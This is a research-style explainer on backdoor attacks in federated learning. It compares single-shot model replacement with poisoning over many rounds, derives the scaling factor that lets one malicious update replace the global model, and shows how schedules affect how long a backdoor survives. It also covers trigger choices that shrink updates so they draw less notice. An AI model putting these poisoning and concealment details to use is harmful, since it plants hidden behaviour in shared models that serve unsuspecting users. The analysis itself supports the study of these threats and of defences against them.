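# Single-shot and continuous backdoor attacks in federated learning: how attack timing affects how long a backdoor survives

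## Federated learning, backdoors and attack schedules

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model to a central server, which combines the changes from many clients into one shared model. Google uses the method for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for its Siri assistant, as Zhang, Panda and colleagues note in *Neurotoxin* (2022).

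The server has no access to the training data, so it cannot check what a client has trained on. A malicious client can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the shared model give an output the attacker chose whenever the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. The model works as usual on other inputs. These backdoors tend to fade once only honest clients train the model, and how long they last depends partly on the timing of the attack. An attacker may poison one round of training, a few dozen rounds, or every round for as long as it has access. Researchers have tested all of these patterns, but they often use conflicting names for them and measure different things.

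### One round of federated averaging

Most systems combine the clients' work by federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe as the most used method of its kind. Let $N$ be the number of all clients and $m$ the number that take part in one round. At round $t$ the server holds the global model $G^t$, which is a long list of numerical weights. It picks $m$ clients at random and sends each of them $G^t$. Client $i$ trains the model on its own data for a few passes and obtains a local model $L_i^{t+1}$. It then returns the difference $L_i^{t+1} - G^t$, its update. The server averages the updates and moves the global model by some fraction of that average:

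$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i \in S_t}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

$S_t$ is the set of the $m$ selected clients, and $\eta$ is the server learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves towards the average of the local models. The new global model equals that average at $\eta = 1$ and moves a tenth of the way towards it at $\eta = 0.1$. A single client's update therefore has weight $\eta/m$, or one hundredth when ten clients take part and $\eta$ is 0.1. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor in one round has to overcome that dilution.

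The symbols differ between papers, which can mislead readers. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, use the same rule but write $n$ for the number of selected clients. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write $n$ for the number of all clients and divide by it, so their server learning rate is $N/m$ times the $\eta$ above. Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 100 clients, ten of which take part in each round. They report a rate of 1, which is 0.1 in the notation above. For a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, 100 of them per round, they report a rate of 800, which is about 1 in this notation.

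Some researchers also weight each client's update in proportion to its number of training examples, as in the original form of federated averaging. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) and *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) both do this. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, gives every client equal weight, since a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset.

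The ratio of $m$ to $N$ determines how often an attacker is selected. Sun and colleagues describe a realistic network of mobile devices as having ten million clients or more, with perhaps 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. With 1,000 participants per round, one phone among ten million would be selected about once in 10,000 rounds, and according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, common image and word-prediction tasks converge in fewer rounds than that. In their own CIFAR-10 experiment, a client is selected about once in ten rounds. Small simulations thus give an attacker many more opportunities than a large deployment would. An attack is still possible after convergence because clients keep updating a federated model throughout its use, but this also exposes any backdoor to a steady supply of honest updates.

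### What a backdoor does and what the attacker controls

Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, while it still recognises other cars. Another of their backdoors causes a next-word prediction model to suggest "delicious" after a user types "pasta from Astoria is". These triggers occur in ordinary photographs or sentences, so nobody has to tamper with the input when the model is used. The researchers call such backdoors semantic. Other attacks use a pixel pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, which someone has to add before the model will misclassify the image.

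To train the striped-car backdoor, the attacker mixes 20 mislabelled images into every batch of 64 and leaves the rest clean. Training on the clean images keeps the model working on its main task. The attacker also wants to preserve the model's general accuracy because an attack that ruined it would be easy to notice.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume an attacker with full control over one or several clients, for instance through malware on phones. The attacker chooses those clients' training data and how they train, including the learning rate and the number of passes. It can also alter the weights before submitting them and change its method from round to round. It does not control the server's averaging rule or the honest clients. Wang and colleagues call this attacker white-box and distinguish it from a black-box attacker, who can only swap the client's dataset and must then run the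 normal training procedure. Several malicious clients may cooperate. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues, malicious clients selected in the same round split a single poisoned update between them.

Researchers make widely different assumptions about the share of clients an attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues consider attackers who compromise less than 1% of devices, whereas Dao and colleagues assume the attacker controls 10% of all clients.

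Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of the clients' updates, not the individual ones. It protects privacy, because an update can leak information about the client's training data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it also helps the attacker, because the server can neither detect an abnormal update nor trace it to a client. Much research on defences assumes instead that the server can read every update, as Dao and colleagues do in their evaluation. Wang and colleagues add that inspecting updates, even where possible, may conflict with privacy and fairness, because filters against unusual updates can also exclude honest clients with unusual data.

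### Attack schedules

An attack schedule specifies the rounds in which malicious clients submit poisoned updates. In a single-shot attack, each malicious client submits one poisoned update, usually scaled up so that it survives averaging. With enough scaling, the attacker's model replaces the global one, which is called model replacement. In the simplest case, from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server selects one malicious client once, after five clean rounds, and only honest clients train the model for the next 95 rounds.

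A few-shot attack lasts for a limited number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues call this number AttackNum and vary it to cover the range between single-shot and continuous attacks. The smallest value they tested was 40, because their baseline attack needed that many rounds to reach full success on every trigger. Their longest training run lasted 2,200 rounds with ten clients in each, so 40 poisoned updates made up about 0.2% of all updates.

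Sun and colleagues define a fixed-frequency attack as one in which a single malicious client takes part once every $f$ rounds. They set $f = 1/(\epsilon m)$, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of clients the attacker controls and $m$ is the number of clients per round. With 30 clients per round, an attacker who controls 3.3% of the clients poisons every round, and one who controls 0.33% poisons every tenth round.

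Under random selection, malicious clients poison whenever the server selects them. The number selected in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution because the server samples clients without replacement. The average is $\epsilon m$ per round, as in the fixed schedule, but the number varies from round to round. If 3.3% of clients are malicious and the server selects 30 per round, the average is one, but roughly 36% of rounds would contain no malicious client. Sun and colleagues compared the two schedules and found similar behaviour, with the fixed one slightly more effective. They used the fixed schedule for the rest of their analysis, partly to give the attacker an advantage and partly because its effects are easier to see on a graph.

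Experiments with random client selection often let malicious clients poison only during a set span of rounds, called an attack window. Dao and colleagues use a window of 300 rounds and prefer random selection because they consider it more practical. On CIFAR-10, their attacker controls ten of 100 clients and the server draws ten per round, so about one round in three has no poisoned update and a 300-round window contains some 200 poisoned rounds. *SPA* (2025) tests durability with three malicious clients, random selection and a window from round 2000 to round 2100, then continues training to round 3000. The amount of poisoning therefore depends on how many clients the attacker controls as well as on the length of the window.

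A continuous attack poisons updates in many rounds, and in its strictest form in every round. Xie and colleagues include every malicious client in every round and add honest clients to bring the total to ten. With four malicious clients, 40% of the updates in each round are poisoned. In the few-shot schedule of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker supplies one update in ten, and only in the rounds it attacks.

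### One label, several attacks

The literature uses these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) counts an attack as continuous if it covers all rounds or "a portion of them", which also includes few-shot and fixed-frequency attacks. In the threat model of *Chameleon* (2023), a "continuous" attacker corrupts one client per round for AttackNum rounds, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues call few-shot.

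| Source | Label | What the malicious clients do |
|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Single-shot | One client submits one scaled update |
| Xie and colleagues | Single-shot (Attack A-S) | Several clients submit one scaled update each, in different rounds |
| Dao and colleagues | Single-shot | All malicious clients submit scaled updates in one round |
| Zhang and colleagues | Few-shot, fixed-frequency | One client poisons in each of at least 40 rounds |
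| Sun and colleagues | Fixed-frequency | One client poisons every $f$ rounds |
| *Chameleon* | Continuous | One client poisons in each of a set number of rounds |
| Dao and colleagues | Multi-shot | Any malicious client poisons when selected during the window |
| Xie and colleagues | Multiple-shot (Attack A-M) | All malicious clients poison in every round |

"Single-shot" is the most confusing term, because it can describe what each client does rather than the attack as a whole. Xie and colleagues study a distributed backdoor, in which each malicious client trains on one part of the trigger, and test it under a multiple-shot schedule (Attack A-M) and a single-shot schedule (Attack A-S). In Attack A-S on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, four malicious clients submit one poisoned update each, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, so the global model receives four poisoned updates over seven rounds.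 The conventional attacker in the same comparison, who trains on the whole trigger, submits one poisoned update, in round 18.

Nguyen and colleagues define a single-shot attack as one whose malicious clients are selected in only one round, and Attack A-S does not meet this definition. The difference has practical effects. Xie and colleagues found that their attack performed poorly when all the malicious clients submitted scaled updates in the same round, because the combined effect of the updates damaged the global model. Attacks called "single-shot" in different papers may therefore differ in length or strength.

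Attacks A-M and A-S differ in more than their schedules. In A-S the attacker scales up its updates, while in A-M it relies on many ordinary poisoned updates adding up. For three of the four datasets, the researchers also used a different server learning rate for each attack, 1 in A-M and 0.1 in A-S. Timing is therefore only one possible reason for any difference between the two attacks' curves on those datasets.

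### Success rate, accuracy and lifespan

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs on which the global model gives the attacker's output. If $D_{\text{trig}}$ is the set of triggered test inputs and $\tau$ the output that the attacker wants, then at round $t$

$$\mathrm{ASR}(t) = \frac{\left|\{x \in D_{\text{trig}} : G^t(x) = \tau\}\right|}{|D_{\text{trig}}|}$$

where $G^t(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$. Many papers call the same quantity backdoor accuracy. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right, and an attack normally counts as successful only if both figures are high.

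The choice of test inputs affects what an ASR means. If the target label is "bird" and a tenth of the test images already show birds, a model with no backdoor will have an ASR of about 10%. Xie and colleagues therefore remove test images whose true label is the target. Triggers that the attacker optimises against the model can raise this baseline much further. Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of up to 60% for one such attack on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning had begun. The number of distinct inputs also matters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the striped-car backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photographs, so an ASR near 100% in that experiment covers only three original images.

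Lifespan describes what happens after the attack. Let $T$ be the round of the last poisoned update and $\kappa$ a threshold, often 50%. The lifespan is the number of rounds after $T$ for which the ASR stays above the threshold:

$$L(\kappa) = \max\{s \ge 0 : \mathrm{ASR}(T+j) > \kappa \ \text{ for all } \ 1 \le j \le s\}$$

Zhang and colleagues introduced the measure. They describe it as the number of rounds until the ASR first drops below the threshold, but their formula gives the last round in which the ASR is above it. The two versions give nearly the same number if the ASR only falls, but can give very different numbers if it dips and recovers, as it did on CIFAR-10 after the single-shot attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The definition above follows their description rather than their formula.

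The threshold matters just as much. In one of Zhang and colleagues' next-word prediction experiments, the baseline attack's ASR fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. Lifespan can also be a misleading measure of how fast a backdoor fades if the backdoor never took hold properly. One attack that Dao and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 had a lifespan of zero at a 50% threshold, although its ASR peaked at 50.5% and still averaged 46.6% over the last 30 rounds of the window.

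### Planting, holding and surviving

Evaluating an attack schedule involves three separate questions: how quickly the attack implants the backdoor, how high the attack success rate (ASR) stays while poisoned updates keep arriving, and how long the backdoor survives after they stop.

Single-shot attacks stand out for how quickly they plant a backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the ASR rose to almost 100% as soon as the server averaged in the one scaled update, whereas the baseline attack of Zhang and colleagues needed 40 rounds on their triggers. The two experiments used different tasks and defences, so the size of the gap is only indicative.

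A single-shot attack is over as soon as it lands, so the ASR held during the attack is meaningful only for longer attacks, where it depends on how often the attacker sends poisoned updates. An attacker who sends them every tenth round leaves nine clean rounds in between, during which the backdoor can fade. Bagdasaryan and colleagues summarised their repeated attack by the mean ASR over 100 rounds. Dao and colleagues object that such a mean mixes the level eventually reached with the slow climb towards it, and they report the average over the last 30 rounds of the window instead.

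Measuring how long a backdoor survives requires continuing the experiment after the attacker has left, and some studies of continuous attacks do not do this. Xie and colleagues use Attack A-M to study how easily attackers can insert a backdoor and Attack A-S to study how quickly it fades. Because the attackers in A-M take part in every round, the A-M results cannot show how long a backdoor lasts after a long attack ends.

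In studies that measured both, a high attack success rate (ASR) during the attack has not guaranteed that the backdoor lasts long afterwards. *STAIN-FL* (2026) examined attacks on federated surveillance systems and found that continuous poisoning reached substantially higher peak ASRs than sparse poisoning, averaging 77.1% under federated averaging. In one comparison, however, the continuous attack's backdoor settled below an ASR of 25% within 53 rounds of the attack's end, while the sparse attack's backdoor took 250 rounds.

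## Poisoning in a single round

Model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, offsets the dilution of a single client's update. The attacker works out how much the server will shrink the update and multiplies it by the same factor before sending it.

### Deriving the scaling factor

Let $X$ be the model the attacker wants the server to end up with. It should handle ordinary inputs about as well as the current global model $G^t$ and also contain the backdoor. The attacker trains it, starting from $G^t$, on a mixture of clean and mislabelled data.

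Suppose that the server has selected one malicious client, $a$, and $m-1$ benign ones. Writing the attacker's term separately, the averaging rule becomes

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{m}\left(L_a^{t+1} - G^t\right) + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i \neq a}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

The attacker wants $G^{t+1}$ to equal $X$. Putting $X$ on the left and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$L_a^{t+1} - G^t = \frac{m}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) - \sum_{i \neq a}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

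An attacker who knows $m$ and $\eta$ can compute the first term on the right. It cannot compute the second, which depends on what the other clients are learning in the same round, so it leaves that term out and submits

$$\tilde{L}_a^{t+1} - G^t = \gamma\left(X - G^t\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{m}{\eta}$$

In the notation of Bagdasaryan and colleagues this factor is $n/\eta$, which gives the same number. Substituting the scaled update into the averaging rule shows where the global model lands:

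$$G^{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i \neq a}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

The new global model is the attacker's model plus the change that the benign clients would have caused anyway. The attack succeeds if that change is too small to disturb the backdoor.

The remainder shrinks as training goes on. In the early rounds, all clients are learning the same general patterns, such as frequent words or basic image shapes, so their updates point in similar directions and add up. Near convergence, the model has already learned those patterns. A benign client's update can still be sizeable, but it mostly reflects peculiarities of that client's data, which tend to cancel out across clients.

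The cancellation is only approximate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clients' updates were almost at right angles to one another. Nine such updates, each of length $d$, add up to a vector of length about $3d$, compared with $9d$ if they all pointed the same way. If each client's update has a weight of one hundredth, the remainder is about 3% as long as one benign update.

### The case of 100 clients

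In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the factor is 100, which is $100/1$ in their notation and $10/0.1$ in the notation used here.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the global model and 0.58 in the attacker's model. If we ignore the benign updates, the new global value depends on the scaling factor as follows.

| Scaling factor $\gamma$ | Value the attacker submits | New value in the global model | Share of the distance to $X$ |
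|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unscaled) | 0.58 | 0.5008 | 1% |
| 50 | 4.50 | 0.54 | 50% |
| 100 | 8.50 | 0.58 | 100% |
| 200 | 16.50 | 0.66 | 200% |

An unscaled update moves the global model one hundredth of the way to the attacker's model, which is rarely enough to change any prediction. In the last row, two malicious clients each submit a fully scaled update in the same round, so the global model moves twice the intended distance. This explains the damage that Xie and colleagues saw when all their malicious clients sent scaled updates at once.

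*Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compares scaled and unscaled updates on four image datasets. Ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and one malicious client submitted a single update after the model had converged. Averaged over eight pixel-pattern triggers, the attack success rate of the unscaled update was between 0.07% and 2.69%, depending on the dataset. Scaling the update by a factor of 100 raised the averages to between 98.9% and 99.8%.

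The paper reports identical scaled results for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and CIFAR-10 across all eight triggers, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. It also gives the server learning rate as 0.01 in the main text but 0.1 in the appendix, and a scaling factor of 100 is correct only for a rate of 0.1. The gap is wide and also appears on the other two datasets, so neither problem casts much doubt on it.

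### The experiments on images and text

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested three image backdoors that make the model label certain cars as birds. CIFAR-10 contains 30 pictures of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of vertically striped walls. The researchers kept three pictures of each kind for testing and gave the attacker the rest, along with 640 clean images, the same number as every other client had. They gave benign clients no training images with the backdoor feature, which favours the attacker. If benign clients hold similar images, the researchers say, the attack still works but the model forgets the backdoor sooner.

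The model was a small image-recognition network with 2.7 million weights. Benign clients made two passes over their data at a learning rate of 0.1. The malicious client made six passes, starting at a rate of 0.05 and dividing it by ten after every second pass. The researchers chose the lower rate because they had found that it helped the backdoor persist. They included clean images in each training batch for a similar reason. *Chameleon* also used model replacement, at round 3,000, and found that later updates erased a backdoor more easily if it was trained on poisoned images alone.

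For the word-prediction task, the researchers used Reddit posts from November 2017 and treated each of 83,293 users as a client, with an average of 247 posts per user. The network had ten million weights, and the scaling factor was again about 100. The attacker chose a trigger sentence and the word that should complete it, then pasted the sentence over the ends of ordinary text sequences so that the model was trained on it in many contexts. Normal training penalises errors on every word in a sequence, but the attacker penalised errors only on the last word, which kept its model close to the global one in every other respect.

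In both tasks, the attack success rate rose to almost 100% in the round of the attack and then declined over the following 95 benign rounds, while main-task accuracy did not drop. When the malicious client used plain data poisoning, training on backdoor data without scaling its update, it failed to plant the backdoor in a single round.

Some backdoors lasted much longer than others. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car backdoor, perhaps because green cars resemble more of the benign clients' training data. Sentence backdoors with a common trigger or a rare final word disappeared sooner. The backdoor that completes "like driving" with "Jeep" has both weaknesses, but it remained effective for more than 20 rounds. The researchers hypothesize that common phrases appear in benign clients' text and that training on them overwrites the backdoor, but they did not test this separately.

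Model replacement also worked with a pixel-pattern trigger, but the attacker needed far more clean data, about 20,000 images. With less, the attacker's model overfitted and classified most inputs as birds. Unscaled poisoning left the ASR at 10%, no better than chance.

A single update can carry several backdoors. When the attacker trained on ten trigger sentences together, the global model's ASR was at least 90% on each one immediately after the attack, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

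### Why the image backdoor dips and recovers

On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell soon after the attack and then rose again without any further poisoned updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate. The attacker looks for a backdoored model very close to the current global model, but most of the models immediately around that backdoored model do not contain the backdoor. Benign clients train at a higher rate, so their next updates move the global model away from the backdoored one and the ASR drops. The attack still shifted the global model in the direction of the backdoor, so further training is likely to reach another model that contains the backdoor.

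The word-prediction backdoors showed no such initial drop. About 94% of the weights in the word-prediction network are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. A client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its text. If the trigger sentence is rare, few benign clients change the weights the backdoor depends on, so these stay close to the values the attacker set.

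The explanation for images is plausible but incomplete. The researchers say that a higher learning rate for the attacker would prevent the drop but make the model more conspicuous. In an appendix, however, they report that the drop and recovery also disappeared when they cut the initial rate to 0.0001. This does not directly contradict their first claim, because they also limited the size of the attacker's updates in that test, but it leaves the role of the learning rate unclear.

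In a later single-shot test by Nguyen and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 backdoor began to recover after about 20 rounds and reached an ASR of nearly 70% by round 100. On the other three datasets, the ASR kept falling towards zero. The attacker used half the benign clients' learning rate on all four datasets, and CIFAR-10 used the same type of network as Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image set with more classes. The difference in learning rates may account for the dip, but it cannot by itself explain why only the CIFAR-10 backdoor recovered. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the dataset but do not identify which property is responsible.

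*Technical Report* (2022) followed single-shot backdoors for 20 rounds and also found that success peaked at injection, then weakened, and in some cases recovered. Twenty rounds would have been too short to show the recovery Nguyen and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10, so a low ASR shortly after an attack is weak evidence that the backdoor is permanently gone.

### The round of injection

Model replacement can plant a backdoor at any stage of training, but the stage affects how long the backdoor lasts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word-prediction model for 10,000 rounds and injected the "pasta from Astoria is delicious" backdoor at different points. Backdoors injected in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those injected after round 1,000, when the model was already converging, tended to last a long time.

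The sum of benign updates in the derivation affects both how accurately the attack plants the backdoor and how long the backdoor survives. In the attack round, this sum is the error in replacing the global model with the attacker's model. In every later round, a similar sum moves the global model away from where the attack left it. Early in training, the sum is large and consistent in direction, so it overwrites the weights that encode the backdoor. Near convergence, the benign updates largely cancel out and disturb those weights much less.

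That experiment covers one sentence in one task, but studies of image classifiers had similar results. In *Technical Report*, backdoors injected in rounds 5 and 10 had a lower mean ASR over the next 20 rounds than those injected in round 20. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that early injection reduced both the initial ASR and the ASR many rounds later, most clearly on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Early injection also made the model's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rise slowly and stay below its usual level. The paper's attack is single-shot only in the looser sense, since each of 14 malicious clients submits one scaled update in a different round. The global model therefore undergoes 14 large disturbances while it is still learning its main task.

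An attacker cannot choose when the server selects it, but a malicious client selected early could submit a normal update and wait for a later round. Waiting carries little risk in a small simulation, but a phone among millions may not be selected again before the model converges. Early attacks can also matter because people may start using a model before it has fully converged.

### Scaling by too little or too much

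The factor $m/\eta$ gives full replacement, but the attack does not need this exact value. Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the factor in the word-prediction task. With a factor of 100, the ASR reached 100% in the next global model, and it was still high with smaller factors. Evidently, a model can contain the backdoor after moving only part of the way to $X$. A smaller factor also keeps the submitted model closer to the global one and more accurate on the main task.

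This tolerance helps an attacker who does not know $m$ or $\eta$. The researchers suggest that such an attacker could raise the factor each round until the backdoor's accuracy is satisfactory. But that requires participating in several rounds, so the attack is single-shot only if the attacker knows the factor or guesses it well enough the first time.

The evidence on excessive scaling is mixed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that factors above 100 did not ruin the global model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that a larger factor helped up to a point, after which the ASR fell to zero. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images dropped to 10%, the level of random guessing, and the model had to converge again before either task worked, which took longer with larger factors. The two studies differ in task, network and number of scaled updates, any of which could account for the disagreement.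 One overscaled update may do less harm to a word-prediction model, where most weights belong to individual words, than 14 do to an image classifier.

Scaling also helps less where ordinary poisoning already succeeds. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) multiplied the weights of malicious models by five and by ten and found that this raised ASR only slightly and lowered model accuracy.

### The costs of a single shot

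An update multiplied by 100 is very large. Using a factor of 80, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured an update length of 53.3 for the sentence "pasta from Astoria is delicious". Without scaling, it would have been about 0.67. The length also depended on the choice of words. Ending the sentence with the much more common "amazing" reduced it to 37.3, while the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. Replacing "is" in the original sentence with the less frequent "tastes" halved the length to 26.7. An unusual trigger with a common ending therefore needs a smaller update, and it also tends to produce a more durable backdoor. Adding more backdoors to the same update makes it longer.

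The large update used in a single-round attack stands out if the server can inspect it, and norm clipping directly limits it by capping the length of every update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also studied ways to disguise the update as a benign one.

Replacement can also reduce accuracy on the main task. The attacker trains $X$ on data from one or a few clients, and because $X$ replaces the global model, all clients receive its weaknesses. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy with their semantic backdoors. Nguyen and colleagues, using pixel patterns, saw a substantial drop in the attack round on all four datasets. Three of the models largely recovered, but the Tiny-ImageNet model was still at 27.5% accuracy 100 rounds later, whereas their longer, unscaled attack left it at 52.9%. A server that tests each new global model could notice such a sudden drop, even if secure aggregation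 hides the individual updates.

The other main drawback is that the attacker gets only one chance to plant the backdoor and sends nothing afterwards to maintain it. *BAGEL* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect in a system where clients jointly train an image encoder, a network that turns unlabelled pictures into features for other models to use. The attackers submitted updates scaled by 100 once every 100 rounds, and the ASR jumped at each attack and then declined until the next one.

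Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the ASR is high for at least one round, because they consider a security flaw dangerous even if someone later repairs it. Their single-shot attacks clearly meet this standard, but it tests only whether a backdoor was planted, not how long it survives.

Researchers disagree about how realistic the single-shot attack is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than poisoning over many rounds, which requires no privileged access to the training process. Liu and colleagues consider the single-shot attack more practical, because a server that selects clients at random is unlikely to pick malicious ones many times in a row. Model replacement requires more control over the client, since the attacker has to alter the weights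 it submits and know roughly what the server's settings are. Poisoning over many rounds can work with altered training data alone, but only if the server keeps selecting the attacker's clients.

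## Poisoning over many rounds

An attacker who poisons its training data but does not scale up its update moves the global model only a small fraction of the way towards a backdoored one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this the naive approach and use it as the baseline for their own attack. They write that averaging cancels most of the poisoned contribution and the global model soon forgets the rest, so the attacker needs to take part often, and even then the backdoor builds up very slowly. The approach can still work over many rounds because each small step starts from where the earlier ones left the model.

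### How diluted updates add up

Let $u_i^t = L_i^{t+1} - G^t$ be the update of client $i$ in round $t$, and split the selected clients into the malicious ones, $M_t$, and the benign ones, $B_t$. Applying the averaging rule $R$ times gives

$$G^{R} - G^{0} = \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{t=0}^{R-1}\left(\sum_{i \in M_t} u_i^t + \sum_{i \in B_t} u_i^t\right)$$

The global model's total movement is the sum of all the updates, each weighted by $\eta/m$. If $K$ poisoned updates point in roughly the same direction, they move the model $K\eta/m$ times as far as one update applied at full weight. With ten clients per round and $\eta = 0.1$, a hundred such updates move the model about as far as one update scaled by 100.

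Benign updates far outnumber poisoned ones but reinforce each other less. Suppose that one of ten clients submits a poisoned update in each of 100 rounds, all updates have length $d$, and benign updates are at right angles to one another, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues found to be nearly true. The 900 benign updates then add up to a vector of length $30d$, while the 100 poisoned updates, if perfectly aligned, add up to one of length $100d$. This calculation exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because real poisoned updates are less well aligned and some benign updates directly oppose the backdoor.

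Dao and colleagues' test of the distributed backdoor, in which each malicious client trains on one fragment of the trigger, shows that alignment matters. Under random selection on CIFAR-10, the distributed attack reached an average ASR of 37.8% at the end of the attack window, compared with 58.2% for an attack using the whole trigger with the same number of pixels. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, the distributed attack reached 0.2% and the whole-trigger attack 65.2%. Dao and colleagues attribute the gap to the server selecting the malicious clients in different rounds, so that the updates for the separate fragments no longer reinforce each other consistently.

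Xie and colleagues had found that the distributed attack was stronger, but they included every malicious client in every round, partly to remove the effect of random selection. When Dao and colleagues used similar conditions, the distributed attack's ASR and durability improved.

### Why the success rate levels off

When an attacker poisons many rounds, the backdoor strengthens at first and then levels off. In each poisoned round, the attacker starts training from the current global model. Once that model already gives the attacker's output on most triggered inputs, the poisoned examples produce little training error, so the next update adds less to the backdoor. Meanwhile, benign training keeps disturbing the weights that the backdoor depends on, and it can erase more of a stronger backdoor. The success rate therefore fluctuates around the level at which new poisoning replaces what benign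 clients overwrite.

Dao and colleagues' results fit this account. Their malicious clients supplied about 10% of all updates for 300 rounds, yet the whole-trigger attack's success rate peaked at 70.5% on CIFAR-10 and 67.9% on FEMNIST. If poisoned updates had accumulated, an attack that long should have come close to 100%. Two attacks that keep re-optimising the trigger against the current global model did reach 96.9% and 100% on CIFAR-10, but such triggers can fool even an unpoisoned model.

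The balance depends on how much benign data contradicts the attack, which cannot be inferred from the number of malicious clients. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) shows this with a simpler attack that has no trigger. Clients jointly fine-tuned an image classifier while the malicious ones relabelled circles as donuts. When every client's circles carried the wrong label, the attack reached an 80% success rate by round 7. When three malicious clients held 64.3% of the circle images, it reached only 12.6% after 50 rounds. A different malicious group, half of all clients, barely raised the rate above its background level of 0.6%, presumably because it held fewer of the circles.

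The server learning rate $\eta$ affects how quickly the model approaches the balance. Dao and colleagues found that with a higher rate, the backdoor built up faster and reached a higher ASR within the window, but also faded faster afterwards. Since $\eta$ multiplies poisoned and benign updates alike, it should affect the speed more than the final level. The ASR may therefore have been lower at $\eta = 0.1$ partly because the window closed before the backdoor had finished building up.

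### How often the server selects an attacker

Suppose the attacker controls $c$ of the $N$ clients and the server draws $m$ per round at random. The expected number of poisoned updates per round is $cm/N$. Each has weight $\eta/m$, so their combined weight in an average round is

$$\frac{cm}{N}\cdot\frac{\eta}{m} = \frac{\eta c}{N}$$

The number of clients per round cancels out because drawing more clients dilutes each poisoned update but brings in proportionally more of them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that unscaled poisoning becomes much weaker as $m$ grows, which follows from the formula if the number of malicious clients in a round stays fixed.

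If one of 100 clients is malicious and ten are selected per round, that client takes part in about ten of every 100 rounds. If eight of 80,000 clients are malicious and 100 are selected per round, the eight together supply about one update per 100 rounds. The table applies the same arithmetic to several attacks. Its last column follows from the hypergeometric distribution.

| Setting | Malicious clients | Clients per round | Expected poisoned updates in 100 rounds | Expected rounds without one |
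|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% malicious | 1 of 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% malicious | 20 of 100 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Reddit, 0.01% malicious | 8 of 80,000 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| Reddit, 0.5% malicious | 400 of 80,000 | 100 | 50 | 61 |
| Reddit, 2.5% malicious | 2,000 of 80,000 | 100 | 250 | 8 |
| FEMNIST, 10% malicious | 355 of 3,550 | 30 | 300 | 4 |

The number of poisoned updates in the third row averages one per 100-round run but varies widely between runs. The server would select no malicious client in about 37% of runs and would select one in exactly one round in another 37%. This nominally repeated attack would therefore repeat in only the remaining 26%. In a hypothetical network of ten million devices with 1,000 selected per round, an attacker would need 10,000 devices to expect one poisoned update per round.

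The gaps between selections also vary. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) notes that when malicious clients are rare, the wait for the next one roughly follows a geometric distribution. If the chance of selecting one is one in ten per round, the average wait is ten rounds. About half of all waits last seven rounds or less, but about one in eight lasts more than 20. During these long gaps, benign clients can undo much of the attacker's progress. An attack that occurs exactly every ten rounds has the same average wait but no long gaps.

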